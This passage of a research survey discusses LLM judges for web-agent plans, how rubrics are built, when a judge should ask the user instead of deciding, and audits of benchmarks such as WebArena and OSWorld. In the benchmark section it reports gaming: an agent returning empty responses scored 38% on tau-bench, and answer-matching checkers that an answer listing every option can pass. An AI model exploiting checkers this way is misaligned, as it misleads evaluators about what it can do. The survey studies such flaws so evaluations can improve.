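The Universal Verifier almost never approved a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Suppose a judge with the same error rates as in the 140-run test reviewed 100 plans, 80 of them good. It would block about 26 good plans and let through almost none of the bad ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. A developer choosing runs to train an agent on can tolerate losing good ones, but a user waiting for a hotel room would be less willing to accept the delay.

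The figures for the 106 runs overstate how well the verifier agrees with people, because the annotators gave those labels after seeing its verdict and reasons. Using labels the annotators had given beforehand, Rosset and colleagues found a kappa of 0.39, and the verifier had rejected 62% of the runs that people considered successful. The main comparison also scores the older judges against the later labels, which may put them at a disadvantage. Outside annotators may not judge the runs as users would.

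The stronger model made the older judges stricter, and WebJudge's kappa on the 140 runs fell. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

Their other tests support this only partly. When GPT-4o ran the whole Universal Verifier on the 140 runs, kappa was 0.53, well above the WebVoyager judge's 0.31 with the same model, but it still approved 36% of the failed runs. The design therefore improved agreement even with an old model, but bringing false approvals near zero also required a newer one. Giving GPT-4o rubrics written by GPT-5.2 raised its kappa only to 0.54, so its weakness was mostly in scoring.

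### When the detail was the point

Rosset and colleagues make three assumptions about users when deciding whether a run succeeded. A user's primary intent matters most, so someone who asked for a table through Resy will accept one through OpenTable unless they say otherwise. Users forgive small deviations, such as rounding $5.95 to $6. They won't accept purchases they didn't ask for, such as a warranty added to an order.

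These are sensible guesses about most people, but they are wrong for a user who cares about the detail. Suppose the Lisbon user asks for a room through their employer's travel site because the employer won't reimburse any other booking. A judge that looked only at the primary intent would approve a plan to book the same room elsewhere, and the user would have to pay the 456 euros themselves.

The user in this case named the site, but the judge dropped that criterion as unimportant. A rule against adding unstated criteria wouldn't prevent this. The verifier could still record the change, since its list of agent errors includes silently switching sources, but the user would have to read the diagnostic report to find out.

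Small deviations cause a similar problem. Rounding $5.95 to $6 only makes a report less exact, but exceeding the Lisbon limit by six euros costs the user money, and whether they would accept that depends on why they set the limit.

The assumption about purchases can be wrong in the other direction. A user with a pending visa might be delighted if the agent spent 5 euros to make the room refundable. This is still the safest of the three assumptions because it leaves spending decisions to the user. The agent could have offered the option instead of buying it.

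### Can a judge ban criteria that nobody stated?

The obvious way to avoid invented criteria is to forbid any that the user didn't write. The evaluation prompt in *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026), a paper on planning for web agents, tells the judge not to evaluate constraints that are "not explicitly stated". *WebGym* (2026), which creates training tasks for web agents, instructs the model that writes its rubrics not to make up facts absent from the task. Its example is a task that asks for "contact details", for which the rubric shouldn't list particular types of contact details.

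A strict ban on criteria the request doesn't state also removes limits that users really have. When the annotators for *RubricBench* wrote criteria for a walking tour for the elderly, they included rest breaks and accessible routes, although the request mentioned neither. Under the ban, a tour with three hours of steep stairs would pass. Many of the failures in *Implicit Intelligence* would also pass, because its scenarios consist of such unstated limits.

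Rosset and colleagues use a looser rule that a criterion must come from what the task needs. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines rubrics, likewise allows details that are "derivable from the Task Prompt by ordinary reasoning". Rest breaks pass that test because they follow from "elderly", but breakfast fails because nothing in the Lisbon request implies it.

Models are still poor at this kind of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics from five automatic methods with human rubrics. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly didn't help much. Gemini 3 Flash did better with two randomly chosen human criteria (75.4%) than with its own full list.

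A criterion that matches no human one isn't necessarily invented, since the human rubrics were short and left out anything the annotators disagreed on. When the researchers rated how necessary each criterion was, 17.9% of the models' criteria got the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. That difference is much smaller than the matching figures suggest, and missing criteria may be the more serious problem.

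One missing criterion can reverse a verdict. A user in the benchmark asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the assistant to notice that the rate was missing and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. A rubric for the Lisbon booking could reward an agent for confidently choosing one of two conferences.

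A bad rubric can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%.

Examples from similar requests may help a judge write better criteria. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that a model's rubrics for health questions were closer to physicians' rubrics when the model was first given what physicians had written for similar questions. A booking company could keep rubrics from earlier trips and use them to help the judge include criteria about cancellation or access needs. The judge would still have to check that each borrowed criterion suited this user, or the old rubrics would become a new source of invented requirements.

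### A rubric for Lisbon

The judge can label each criterion by where it came from:

| Criterion | Status | Result for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books a hotel room in Lisbon | Stated | Met |
| The booking covers the three nights of the conference | Stated, but the judge must look up the dates | Met if the dates match |
| The hotel is near the venue | Stated, but vague | Depends on the distance |
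| Everything the user must pay for the stay comes to less than 450 euros | The limit is stated, and its scope is implied | Not met, because the bill is 456 euros |
| The agent tells the user that the room is non-refundable before paying | Implied | Not met unless the plan includes this step |
| The user can cancel for free | Invented, unless the judge has evidence that this user needs it | Can't be settled from the request |
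| The hotel serves breakfast | Invented | Leave out |
| The agent compares three booking sites | Invented | Leave out |

Free cancellation could be a conditional criterion that applies only if the user might have to cancel. This is the hard case because the agent's screenshots won't show whether the user is waiting for a visa, whereas in the AirAsia example they showed whether the condition held. If the judge drops the criterion for lack of evidence, it treats the condition as false when it is only unknown.

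*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to avoid this. Its judge marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It approves a run only if every hard requirement is met, fails it if any is unmet, and otherwise can decline to decide. In tests on an Android phone emulator, it gave a verdict on 82% of runs, and 95.1% of those verdicts were correct. A judge that looked once at each run and always gave a verdict was right 78.4% of the time.

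VeriCUA also inspects the app and the available records before it writes the rubric. If the user asks an agent to save a note, the judge first finds the folder where the app stores notes. The request must still justify every hard requirement, so the folder is only a place to look for evidence. In the Lisbon example, the judge might learn from the booking site that taxes appear on a separate line. For recorded runs, however, the inspection includes the agent's own steps, so the judge again risks writing criteria that fit what the agent did.

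### Can the same methods judge a plan?

Some judges score plans before execution, but they use the same rubric for every request. In *WebAnchor* (2026), a model rates web research plans from 0 to 5 on qualities such as goal alignment, coverage of the necessary steps and whether the agent can carry them out. The Lisbon plan could score well on all of these and still exceed the budget, so a judge of bookings also needs criteria drawn from the request.

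*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines what a judge needs once it has a rubric. Its main test uses 2,464 expert-written criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks, so it doesn't address how to find the criteria. The paper's judge, Gandalf, evaluates finished runs and follows three principles.

In reactive verification, the judge chooses what to inspect for each criterion instead of following a fixed sequence. This also works well for plans. A judge could open the conference website to check the Lisbon dates and the hotel's price page to check the total.

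Environment alignment means that the judge works in the agent's environment, with the same files and tools, but cannot change the agent's work. On a second set of tasks, involving calendars, messages and bookings, Gandalf's F1 score for finding unmet criteria was 0.955, while a judge that used the same model but saw only a converted snapshot of the results scored 0.842. The two judges differ in other ways, so access to the environment may not explain the whole gap.

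Only part of this principle applies to a plan, because there is no finished booking to inspect. A judge with read-only access to the calendar and the hotel's website can check the facts the plan relies on, but it can't confirm what the agent will do with them.

Domain guidance is a set of conventions that someone writes once for a whole class of tasks. It doesn't require a finished run, so a judge can apply all of it to a plan. It also gives implied criteria a legitimate source. For example, a booking company could write "compare a stated budget with the full bill" and "report cancellation terms before payment". The judge would then apply these rules to every traveller's request instead of inventing new ones each time.

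The evidence that guidance helps is weak so far. Adding it to Gandalf made no clear difference to F1 (0.877 with guidance and 0.881 without, when the judge also had the environment's special tools), but the judge marked about 2 percentage points more criteria as unmet. Dücker and colleagues point out that many of the banking criteria already included the expected value, and they expect guidance to matter more where criteria leave conventions implicit, as "under 450 euros" does.

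Even a well-informed judge can approve a plan that later events make unsuitable. If the hotel raises its price after approval, the judge can reuse its rubric at the payment page, but it has to check the total again.

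## When should the judge call for a question instead of a verdict?

A judge can read the Lisbon request, look up the conference dates, work out the full bill and still not know whether the plan is good. That may depend on whether the user might have to cancel, which only the user knows. Approving or rejecting the plan would then be a guess, so the judge needs a third verdict that lets it ask the user about the missing information and hold the plan until they answer.

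Many gaps don't call for a question. If the judge can find the missing fact itself, as it can with the conference dates, it should look it up instead of asking. It also has no reason to ask if every plausible answer leads to the same verdict. Even when the answer would change the verdict, the difference may be too small to justify interrupting someone.

### What is an answer worth?

Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer its value of information. A judge should ask a question when the answer is expected to avoid more loss than asking would cause.

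The earlier calculation from the user's words gave the Lisbon plan a 0.78 chance of being acceptable, and so a 0.22 chance of being unacceptable. Suppose a wrong non-refundable booking costs the user the 420-euro room rate, and they value the attention needed to answer a question at 5 euros. Approving the plan without asking has an expected loss of 0.22 × 420, or about 92 euros, which is more than 5, so the judge should ask. If the user could cancel the room for free, a wrong booking would only cause trouble they might value at perhaps 10 euros. The expected loss would then be about 2 euros, which is less than 5, so the judge should approve the plan without asking.

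The judge is equally unsure in both cases. If p is the chance that the plan is acceptable, L the loss from a wrong booking and c the cost of a question, asking beats approving when

p < 1 − c / L

For the non-refundable room, the judge should ask unless it is at least 98.8% sure. For the refundable one, 50% is enough.

The judge could also reject the plan without asking. Suppose that rejecting a good plan costs the user 20 euros, because the agent has to search again and may return with a worse room:

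| | Expected loss, non-refundable room | Expected loss, refundable room |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without asking | 0.22 × 420 = 92.40 euros | 0.22 × 10 = 2.20 euros |
| Reject without asking | 0.78 × 20 = 15.60 euros | 0.78 × 20 = 15.60 euros |
| Ask, then decide | 5 euros | 5 euros |

A judge that couldn't ask would reject the non-refundable room, so the user's answer is worth about 16 euros, not 92. That is still more than the 5 euros that asking costs. But if the agent had also found a similar room with free cancellation for 440 euros in total, rejecting the non-refundable one would cost the user almost nothing, and the judge could send the plan back without disturbing them.

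### Ask about the goal or about the plan?

All these figures assume that the answer settles whether the plan is acceptable, but the answers to many reasonable questions don't. The 0.78 came from two possible goals, a short walk to the venue and a low price, so the judge might ask which matters more. If the user chooses the short walk, the plan is acceptable with probability 0.9. Approving it then has an expected loss of 42 euros and rejecting it 18. If they choose the low price, the probability is 0.3, and the losses are 294 and 6 euros. The judge rejects the plan either way, so learning the user's goal doesn't change the verdict and the question wastes their time.

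A better question describes the plan: "The total is 456 euros with taxes, and you can't get a refund if you cancel. Do you want this room?" A yes or no settles both the budget and the cancellation terms, and the judge doesn't need to know the user's reason.

Some systems choose questions by information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses this approach for agents that call tools. By that measure, the question about walking distance and price looks useful. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that information gain can favour questions whose answers have no bearing on the task. Their own system, REVOIR, estimates the value of information by simulation:

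1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible questions and imagines how a user with each intention would answer.
3. It estimates how good the assistant's next action would be after each answer.
4. It asks the best question only if the expected result, minus the cost of asking and answering, is better than acting now.

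On deliberately ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a second test, an assistant planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only an eleventh as many questions.

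REVOIR also counts corrections as a source of information. In one version of the factual test, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. A refundable booking also lets the user correct a mistake after reading the confirmation, but a correction comes too late once the agent has paid for a non-refundable room.

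More reasoning didn't have the same effect as an explicit calculation. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at any reasoning effort above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether it needed more information.

### How can a system tell that it needs to ask?

A judge has to detect that something is unresolved before it can estimate what an answer is worth. KnowNo, an early method for robots presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), does this by checking whether more than one next action is plausible. A language model scores several possible actions, and a statistical method called conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to set a cutoff, so that the actions scoring above it include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The robot acts if only one action remains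 and asks for help if several do.

Suppose the scores are 0.6 for booking the original Lisbon room, 0.3 for a refundable room and 0.1 for a serviced apartment. With a cutoff of 0.2, the first two options remain, so the agent asks the user. The 90% is an average and holds only if new requests resemble the examples. The cutoff is also the same whether a mistake would cost 10 euros or 420, so KnowNo can show that more than one option is plausible but not whether the choice is important enough to ask about.

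Software tools make the open choices easier to list, because each tool has named parameters. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, track which values are still possible for each one. Suppose a hotel-booking tool needs the number of guests, which could be one or two, and the type of rate, which could be refundable or not. If nothing favours any of these values, there are four possible calls to the tool, each with probability 0.25. The value of a question is

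value = expected probability of the best call after the answer − probability of the best call now

An answer about refunds leaves two possible calls, each with probability 0.5. Before the question, the most likely call had probability 0.25, so the question is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The system subtracts a penalty if it has already asked about the same parameter, and it stops asking when no remaining question is worth enough.

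This bookkeeping can prevent a needless question. In one of their examples, a user says "call Alex from work", and the phone has two contacts named Alex. An agent that looks only at the name will ask which Alex to call, even though only one has a work number.

SAGE-Agent, which uses this method, increased coverage of ambiguous tasks by 7% to 39% over strong alternatives and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. Suri and colleagues tested it on ClarifyBench, their benchmark of 716 samples from five areas, including travel booking and stock trading. Some of the requests are clear, some are ambiguous, and some can't be carried out as written.

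The formula treats every wrong call as equally bad, so a question about the type of bed can score as high as one about refunds. It also covers only the tool's parameters. If the hotel site's tool takes a room number and two dates, the agent can fill in all three with confidence and never ask whether the user might cancel.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, instead asks the model for two numbers. Action confidence is how likely the next step is to advance the task. Request uncertainty is how much the request leaves open, from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one missing critical details. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask the user for clarification. A single confidence score would mix up the two in the Lisbon case, where an agent can be almost certain that "Reserve" will book the room but unsure whether the user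 wants it.

The test used versions of WebShop and a simulated household in which half the requests lacked details. These F1 scores are averages over five models. The last row shows a hypothetical agent that always asks.

| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for action and request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
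| Ask every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the scores helped a great deal, but the results were still poor. On shopping, only one of the five models had a higher F1 than the agent that always asks, and GPT-5.1 asked a question for roughly one in ten of the requests that lacked details. The comparison with that agent shows how weak the models were at telling these requests from complete ones. Always asking would still be a bad policy in practice, because needless questions annoy users and F1 does not account for how much.

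Average task success also fell slightly, from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes this to the model dividing its reasoning between doing the task and examining the request, though the drop is small enough to be chance. A separate judge wouldn't have to divide its reasoning this way because it doesn't do the shopping.

Other signals may catch cases that a single score misses. *CLAIM* (2026) compared entropy, a statistical measure of a model's uncertainty, with the model's own judgement of whether a question was ambiguous. The two measures caught different cases, and relying on either alone led to worse decisions about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask based on the value of clarification, and compares this with methods that ask whenever a score for ambiguity, uncertainty or expected benefit passes a fixed threshold.

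### How often do agents ask?

Without special instructions, agents rarely ask, as AM-Bench found for missing constraints. The study of research agents by Wen and colleagues shows what they do instead. It sorts responses to incomplete questions into three groups. An agent could ask the user, state an assumption and carry on, or show no sign of having noticed the gap. These are the results on one of its three benchmarks after the researchers removed all the kinds of detail they were studying:

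| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | −63% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | −65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | −60% |

Across all three benchmarks, quality fell by 26% to 65%. Part of GPT-5.4's loss probably comes from the runs where it asked a question, because there was no user to reply and a question scores badly as a research report. The other two agents are small models trained to answer in one go, which partly explains why they rarely asked.

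One question in the study was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the surgery was left out of the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. Nothing in the shortened question pointed to tonsils, so the agent had little chance of guessing the right topic. But the agent could have noticed that the question didn't specify the kind of bleeding.

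Stating an assumption lets the user see what the agent assumed, but under three of the four types of omission, runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than runs in which the agent noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the unnoticed gaps were often mild enough for the agent to guess correctly, while the gaps it noticed were more serious. If so, the more serious gaps caused the loss, and stating the assumption didn't prevent it. A judge can use a stated assumption in a plan as a clue to where a question may be needed.

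Agents can do much better when someone tells them to ask. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tested four agents on recommending a book from a catalogue of 20,000. Each request came in three versions with the same requirements. The simulated user either stated every requirement at the start, stated one and gave the rest when asked, or kept at least one secret throughout. Average success was 97.5% when the user stated everything, 75.6% when the agent had to ask, and 28.3% when the user kept something secret.

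In the middle version, a single broad question was enough to get every remaining requirement, but agents often didn't ask it. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the test, got almost everything right when the user volunteered the information but succeeded in fewer than half of the runs in which it had to ask. It succeeded in all 101 of those runs in which it learned every requirement. When instructed to ask about unstated requirements first, every agent succeeded at least 93% of the time. The agents could therefore ask questions and use the answers, but often didn't ask when they needed to. By returning the third verdict, a judge could give them the same reminder only when a plan needed it.

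The user refuses to reveal the hidden requirement, so the agent can find it only by proposing books and seeing which ones the user rejects. The 28.3% therefore doesn't measure a failure to ask. In 78% of the failed runs, the agent recommended a book it had never proposed. A simple program that listed the possible requirements and crossed off any that a rejected book met solved 43 of 45 such tasks. A judge could reason the same way when a user turns down a hotel without explaining why. If the room was cheap and close to the venue but non-refundable, the next plan should include a refundable one.

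A booking can need the user's input even if the request was complete. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, built 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as shopping and email. Some leave the goal open, some are impossible as written, and others need the user's approval at a certain point. The last column gives the results for Claude Opus 4.7, the best agent overall, when it worked by writing code:

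| Reason to contact the user | Example from the paper | Possible equivalent in Lisbon | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is underspecified | The user wants to return "the shirt" but bought several | The calendar shows two conferences | 50.0% |
| The goal is infeasible | The larger size is out of stock | Every room near the venue costs more than 450 euros | 61.8% |
| The action needs confirmation | The price has gone up | Taxes at checkout take the bill to 456 euros | 60.8% |
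| Two or three of these together | – | – | 35.7% |

Its overall success rate was 48.6%. GPT-5.5's was 41.8%, rising to 78.1% when it had all the user's information from the start and falling to 12.8% when the user refused to answer. The 41.8% counts only attempts in which the agent also asked the expected questions, so the gap between it and the 78.1% is somewhat overstated. Even so, most of the difficulty came from dealing with the user.

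The agents had trouble with more than asking. Some never noticed the problem or made up the missing detail, and others asked questions too vague for the user to help. Some got a good answer but then forgot a requirement from the original request, and others asked several questions together and mixed up the replies. A judge should therefore check the revised plan against both the answer and the original request. For example, if the Lisbon user replies that they need free cancellation, the agent may come back with a refundable room for 500 euros, which is more than the original request allowed.

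### What if the user says yes without reading?

Every question takes some of the user's attention, and more questions don't guarantee better results. In AppWorld-UL, some agents asked more than others and still did worse. Users who get needless questions may also start clicking "yes" without reading, which would make important questions less useful.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well people review an agent's plans. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people could change the plan and whether they took part in carrying it out.

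Taking part helped people repair weak plans and correct mistakes during execution. It didn't help them judge when to trust the agent, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong plans misled them. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, people made the plan worse. The agents are old now, but a newer agent's mistaken plans may be even easier to believe.

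Careless approval changes the Lisbon calculation. Let r be the share of bad plans that users approve anyway. The expected loss from asking is then

5 + 0.22 × 420 × r

Asking costs 5 euros if users catch every bad plan. If they approve one bad plan in five, the cost rises to about 23 euros, while rejecting the plan outright costs 15.60 euros. In this example, asking is the best choice only if users miss fewer than about 11% of bad plans. If users approve nearly everything, the judge would serve them better by sending plans with non-refundable rooms back to the agent.

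The wording of the question can probably reduce r. A user shown a ten-step plan with an "Approve" button has to find the problem, even though the plan may well mention the cancellation terms in step seven. The judge has already identified the point in doubt, so it can ask about only that.

### What if the user doesn't know yet?

People often discover what they want only when they see something they don't want. Narasimhan and Narasimhan cite a collection of 11,348 conversations in which people recommended films to each other. People's first stated requirements about genre, period or origin came unprompted in 36% of cases, in answer to a question in 52%, and only after a suggestion in 12%. Wen and colleagues similarly say that people doing research may not understand their own question well enough to state it precisely.

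If the judge asks such a user "How near is near?", the user may just make up a number. It would be easier for them to choose between two real options, such as a room 800 metres from the venue for 456 euros and one three kilometres away for 380 euros. Their choice would also show how they weigh distance against price, which they might struggle to put into words. This takes longer than asking a plain question because the agent has to find a second room first.

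Sometimes the user can't know the answer yet. Someone waiting for a visa decision can't say whether they will be able to travel, and more questions about it won't help. A refundable room will, because it lets them put off the decision. If it costs 420 euros and a non-refundable one costs 400, the extra 20 euros are worth paying when the chance of having to cancel is above 20/420, or about 5%. The judge can't choose the more expensive room on the user's behalf, but it can ask whether they would pay 20 euros more to be able to cancel for a refund.

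## Where do web-agent benchmarks leave the goal open, and what does that do to their scores?

In many web-agent benchmarks, the agent can't ask anyone to clarify its instruction. It acts on the instruction, and a program then checks whether it succeeded. If the instruction has two reasonable readings and the program accepts only one, an agent that chose the other fails, even if a real user would have been happy with the result. Researchers who audited these benchmarks found many wrong verdicts, but unclear instructions explain only some of them.

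### How a benchmark task is built

A task usually has an instruction, an environment and a checker. The agent reads the instruction and works in the environment, a website or desktop that is often a copy researchers can reset between runs. The checker is a program that compares the result with what the authors expected. The instruction and the checker are both supposed to match the hidden specification, which is the task the authors have in mind.

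Suppose someone turned the Lisbon request into a benchmark task, with a copy of a booking site and a checker that looks for a three-night reservation under 450 euros. The task's writer might intend the limit to include tax but not say so in the instruction. An agent that books the 420-euro room then fails because it read the limit in a way the instruction allows. Or the instruction might clearly say "with tax", but the checker wrongly looks up the advertised price and passes a bill of 456 euros.

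*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that a benchmark should meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. An instruction that leaves out the tax breaks this condition, because a capable agent can fail by choosing the wrong reading. Outcome validity means that the checker's verdict correctly shows whether the agent succeeded, which is not the case when the checker misses the tax.

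Task validity can also fail because an agent can pass a task without the ability it is meant to test. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes deliberately impossible airline tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returned empty responses passed these tasks and scored 38% overall, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o.

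The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is based on the two conditions. Of the ten popular benchmarks checked against it, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

### Four reviews of WebArena

WebArena, released in 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a map and the code-hosting site GitLab. Depending on the task, its checkers compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, look at the address of the final page, or inspect what the agent changed on the site.

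In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the 684 tasks that don't use the map. Agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed the same 229. The researchers reviewed these by hand and judged about 134 to be faulty, 75 because of annotation errors, which include ambiguous instructions, and 59 because of how the checker evaluated the answer. For example, some checkers required an exact match although the instruction hadn't told the agent to return only the answer.

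If no agent can pass the 134 faulty tasks, the highest possible score is 550 out of 684, or about 80%. The true ceiling could be higher, because an agent can sometimes guess which reading the checker accepts. It could also be lower, because nobody reviewed the 455 tasks that at least one agent had passed. The paper's introduction attributes all of the missing 20% to ambiguous instructions and annotation errors, but by the paper's own count these account for only 11% of tasks, and checker problems make up the rest of the 20%.

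A low ceiling on scores makes good agents hard to tell apart. Miyai and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored nearly the same on WebArena. On WebChoreArena, their own set of longer and more carefully worded tasks, the three models scored 23.1%, 36.8% and 48.3%. The new tasks are also harder, so clearer wording may explain only part of the wider gaps.

The company H tested its agent Surfer 2 on all 812 tasks in October 2025. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) report in *Surfer 2* that they first corrected 71 of the tasks. They changed one reference answer from 24 orders to 21, fixed the misspelling "canlled", and replaced "around" with "near" in a task about places. They describe five kinds of correction but don't say how many tasks needed each. Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with the corrections and 67.4% without them, so correcting almost 9% of the tasks raised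 the score by only 2.2 percentage points. The company had an interest in finding errors that lowered its agent's score, but it published both scores.

Surfer 2 solved 84.9% of tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. Andreux and colleagues suggest that most of its remaining failures came from getting stuck while exploring a site. On an ambiguous task, ten attempts also let an agent try several readings of the goal until one passes, but a real user would have to accept the first booking it made.

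The software company ServiceNow went further and reviewed every task, reference answer and checker. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes the corrected benchmark. It doesn't count the faults by type, but it gives an example of a false approval. If a task required the agent to find some data, the original checker could pass an agent that only opened the right page. The corrected checker also requires the agent to report that it was retrieving data, and to return the data.

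False approvals like this one raise scores, while the errors Miyai and colleagues counted lower them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in WebArena's string matching overstate agents' performance by 5.2%. A checker that only looks for the right words somewhere in an answer can pass an agent that lists every possible answer. With errors in both directions, a benchmark's total score can look about right while many individual verdicts are wrong.

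The fourth review, from October 2026, covers WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in four setups and reviewed every failed run. All four setups had a memory aid that tracked progress, and two also had a written guide for most of the tasks. The action limit was either 15 or 25.

| Setup | Passed by the original checker | Successful after human review |
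|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 | 58 |
| 25 actions, no guide | 43 | 57 |
| 15 actions, with guide | 49 | 61 |
| 25 actions, with guide | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers found 47 false rejections among 468 failed runs, about one in ten. Correcting them raised the four scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to the original checker, the agent without a guide completed six fewer tasks when it was allowed more actions, but after the review the difference was only one task. The agent attempted each task once in each setup, so small differences could be due to chance.

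Gan and colleagues corrected a verdict only if the agent had demonstrably done the task and the checker had rejected it because of a documented limitation, such as strict formatting or a missed change on the site. None of their 16 failure types covers an unclear instruction. They would probably have listed an agent that chose a different reading of the instruction under "wrong value or entity", which was the main cause of 6 of the 102 failures they classified. The 47 false rejections they found therefore measure checker errors and don't show how often the goal was open.

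### Are other benchmarks any better?

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) extended this kind of review to five benchmarks, sampling 150 published runs that had been scored as failures. Two language models labelled all 150. Two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Really successes | Broken tasks | Unclear |
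|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites, with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. Dong and colleagues attribute the five WebArena errors to answer matching. In one case, the agent correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book, but was still marked as failing. The broken tasks were impossible for other reasons. One asked for the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery, and in several others the search engines were down or blocked automated visitors.

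The samples are small, so five errors in 23 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 42%. The labellers also disagreed. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, one language model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one group of people marked 20.2% as wrong. Those runs included all the hard cases, so disagreement was likely, but it shows that even careful reviewers can differ over whether an agent followed the instruction.

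The results for OSWorld agree fairly well with a separate review. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. They found no false approvals among the passes. Two annotators reviewed the failures and agreed that 34 of them, about one in five, were false rejections. Correcting these would raise the agent's success rate from about 56% to about 65%.

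Wrong verdicts from a benchmark's checkers also distort tests of judges. Cui and colleagues built a judge of finished runs and compared its approvals with the verdicts of OSWorld's own checkers, which matched 79.2% of them. The human-corrected verdicts matched 94.0% of the same approvals. Most of the judge's apparent false approvals were successes that the checkers had missed.

### Is the instruction or the checker at fault?

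Cui and colleagues trace the false rejections to several causes, including ambiguous task descriptions, but don't count how many came from each. In their examples, the causes can be hard to separate.

In one task, the agent had to identify a photo of Mount Hua, in China, and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The checker rejected that name, though it accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg". This is plainly a checker error, since the instruction was clear about what the user wanted.

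Another task asked for a new column in a table that already had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the checker looked only at column C. Cui and colleagues call the instruction ambiguous, but one could equally call the checker too narrow. If the user needs the new column in C, perhaps because a formula elsewhere reads from it, the instruction left out a real constraint and should name the column. Otherwise, the checker enforced a requirement the user didn't have and should accept the new column anywhere in the sheet.

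A third task asked for Chrome's language to be changed to Korean. The agent did this with typed system commands but was marked as failing, which Cui and colleagues blame on a checker that allowed for only one solution. Andreux and colleagues describe what seems to be the same task differently. They report that the benchmark's human evaluators had labelled it infeasible because Chrome showed no language selector, and that Surfer 2 completed it through the terminal anyway. The instruction can mean "get Chrome into Korean by any method" or "use Chrome's own settings". Under the second reading, the agent should report that the task can't be done.

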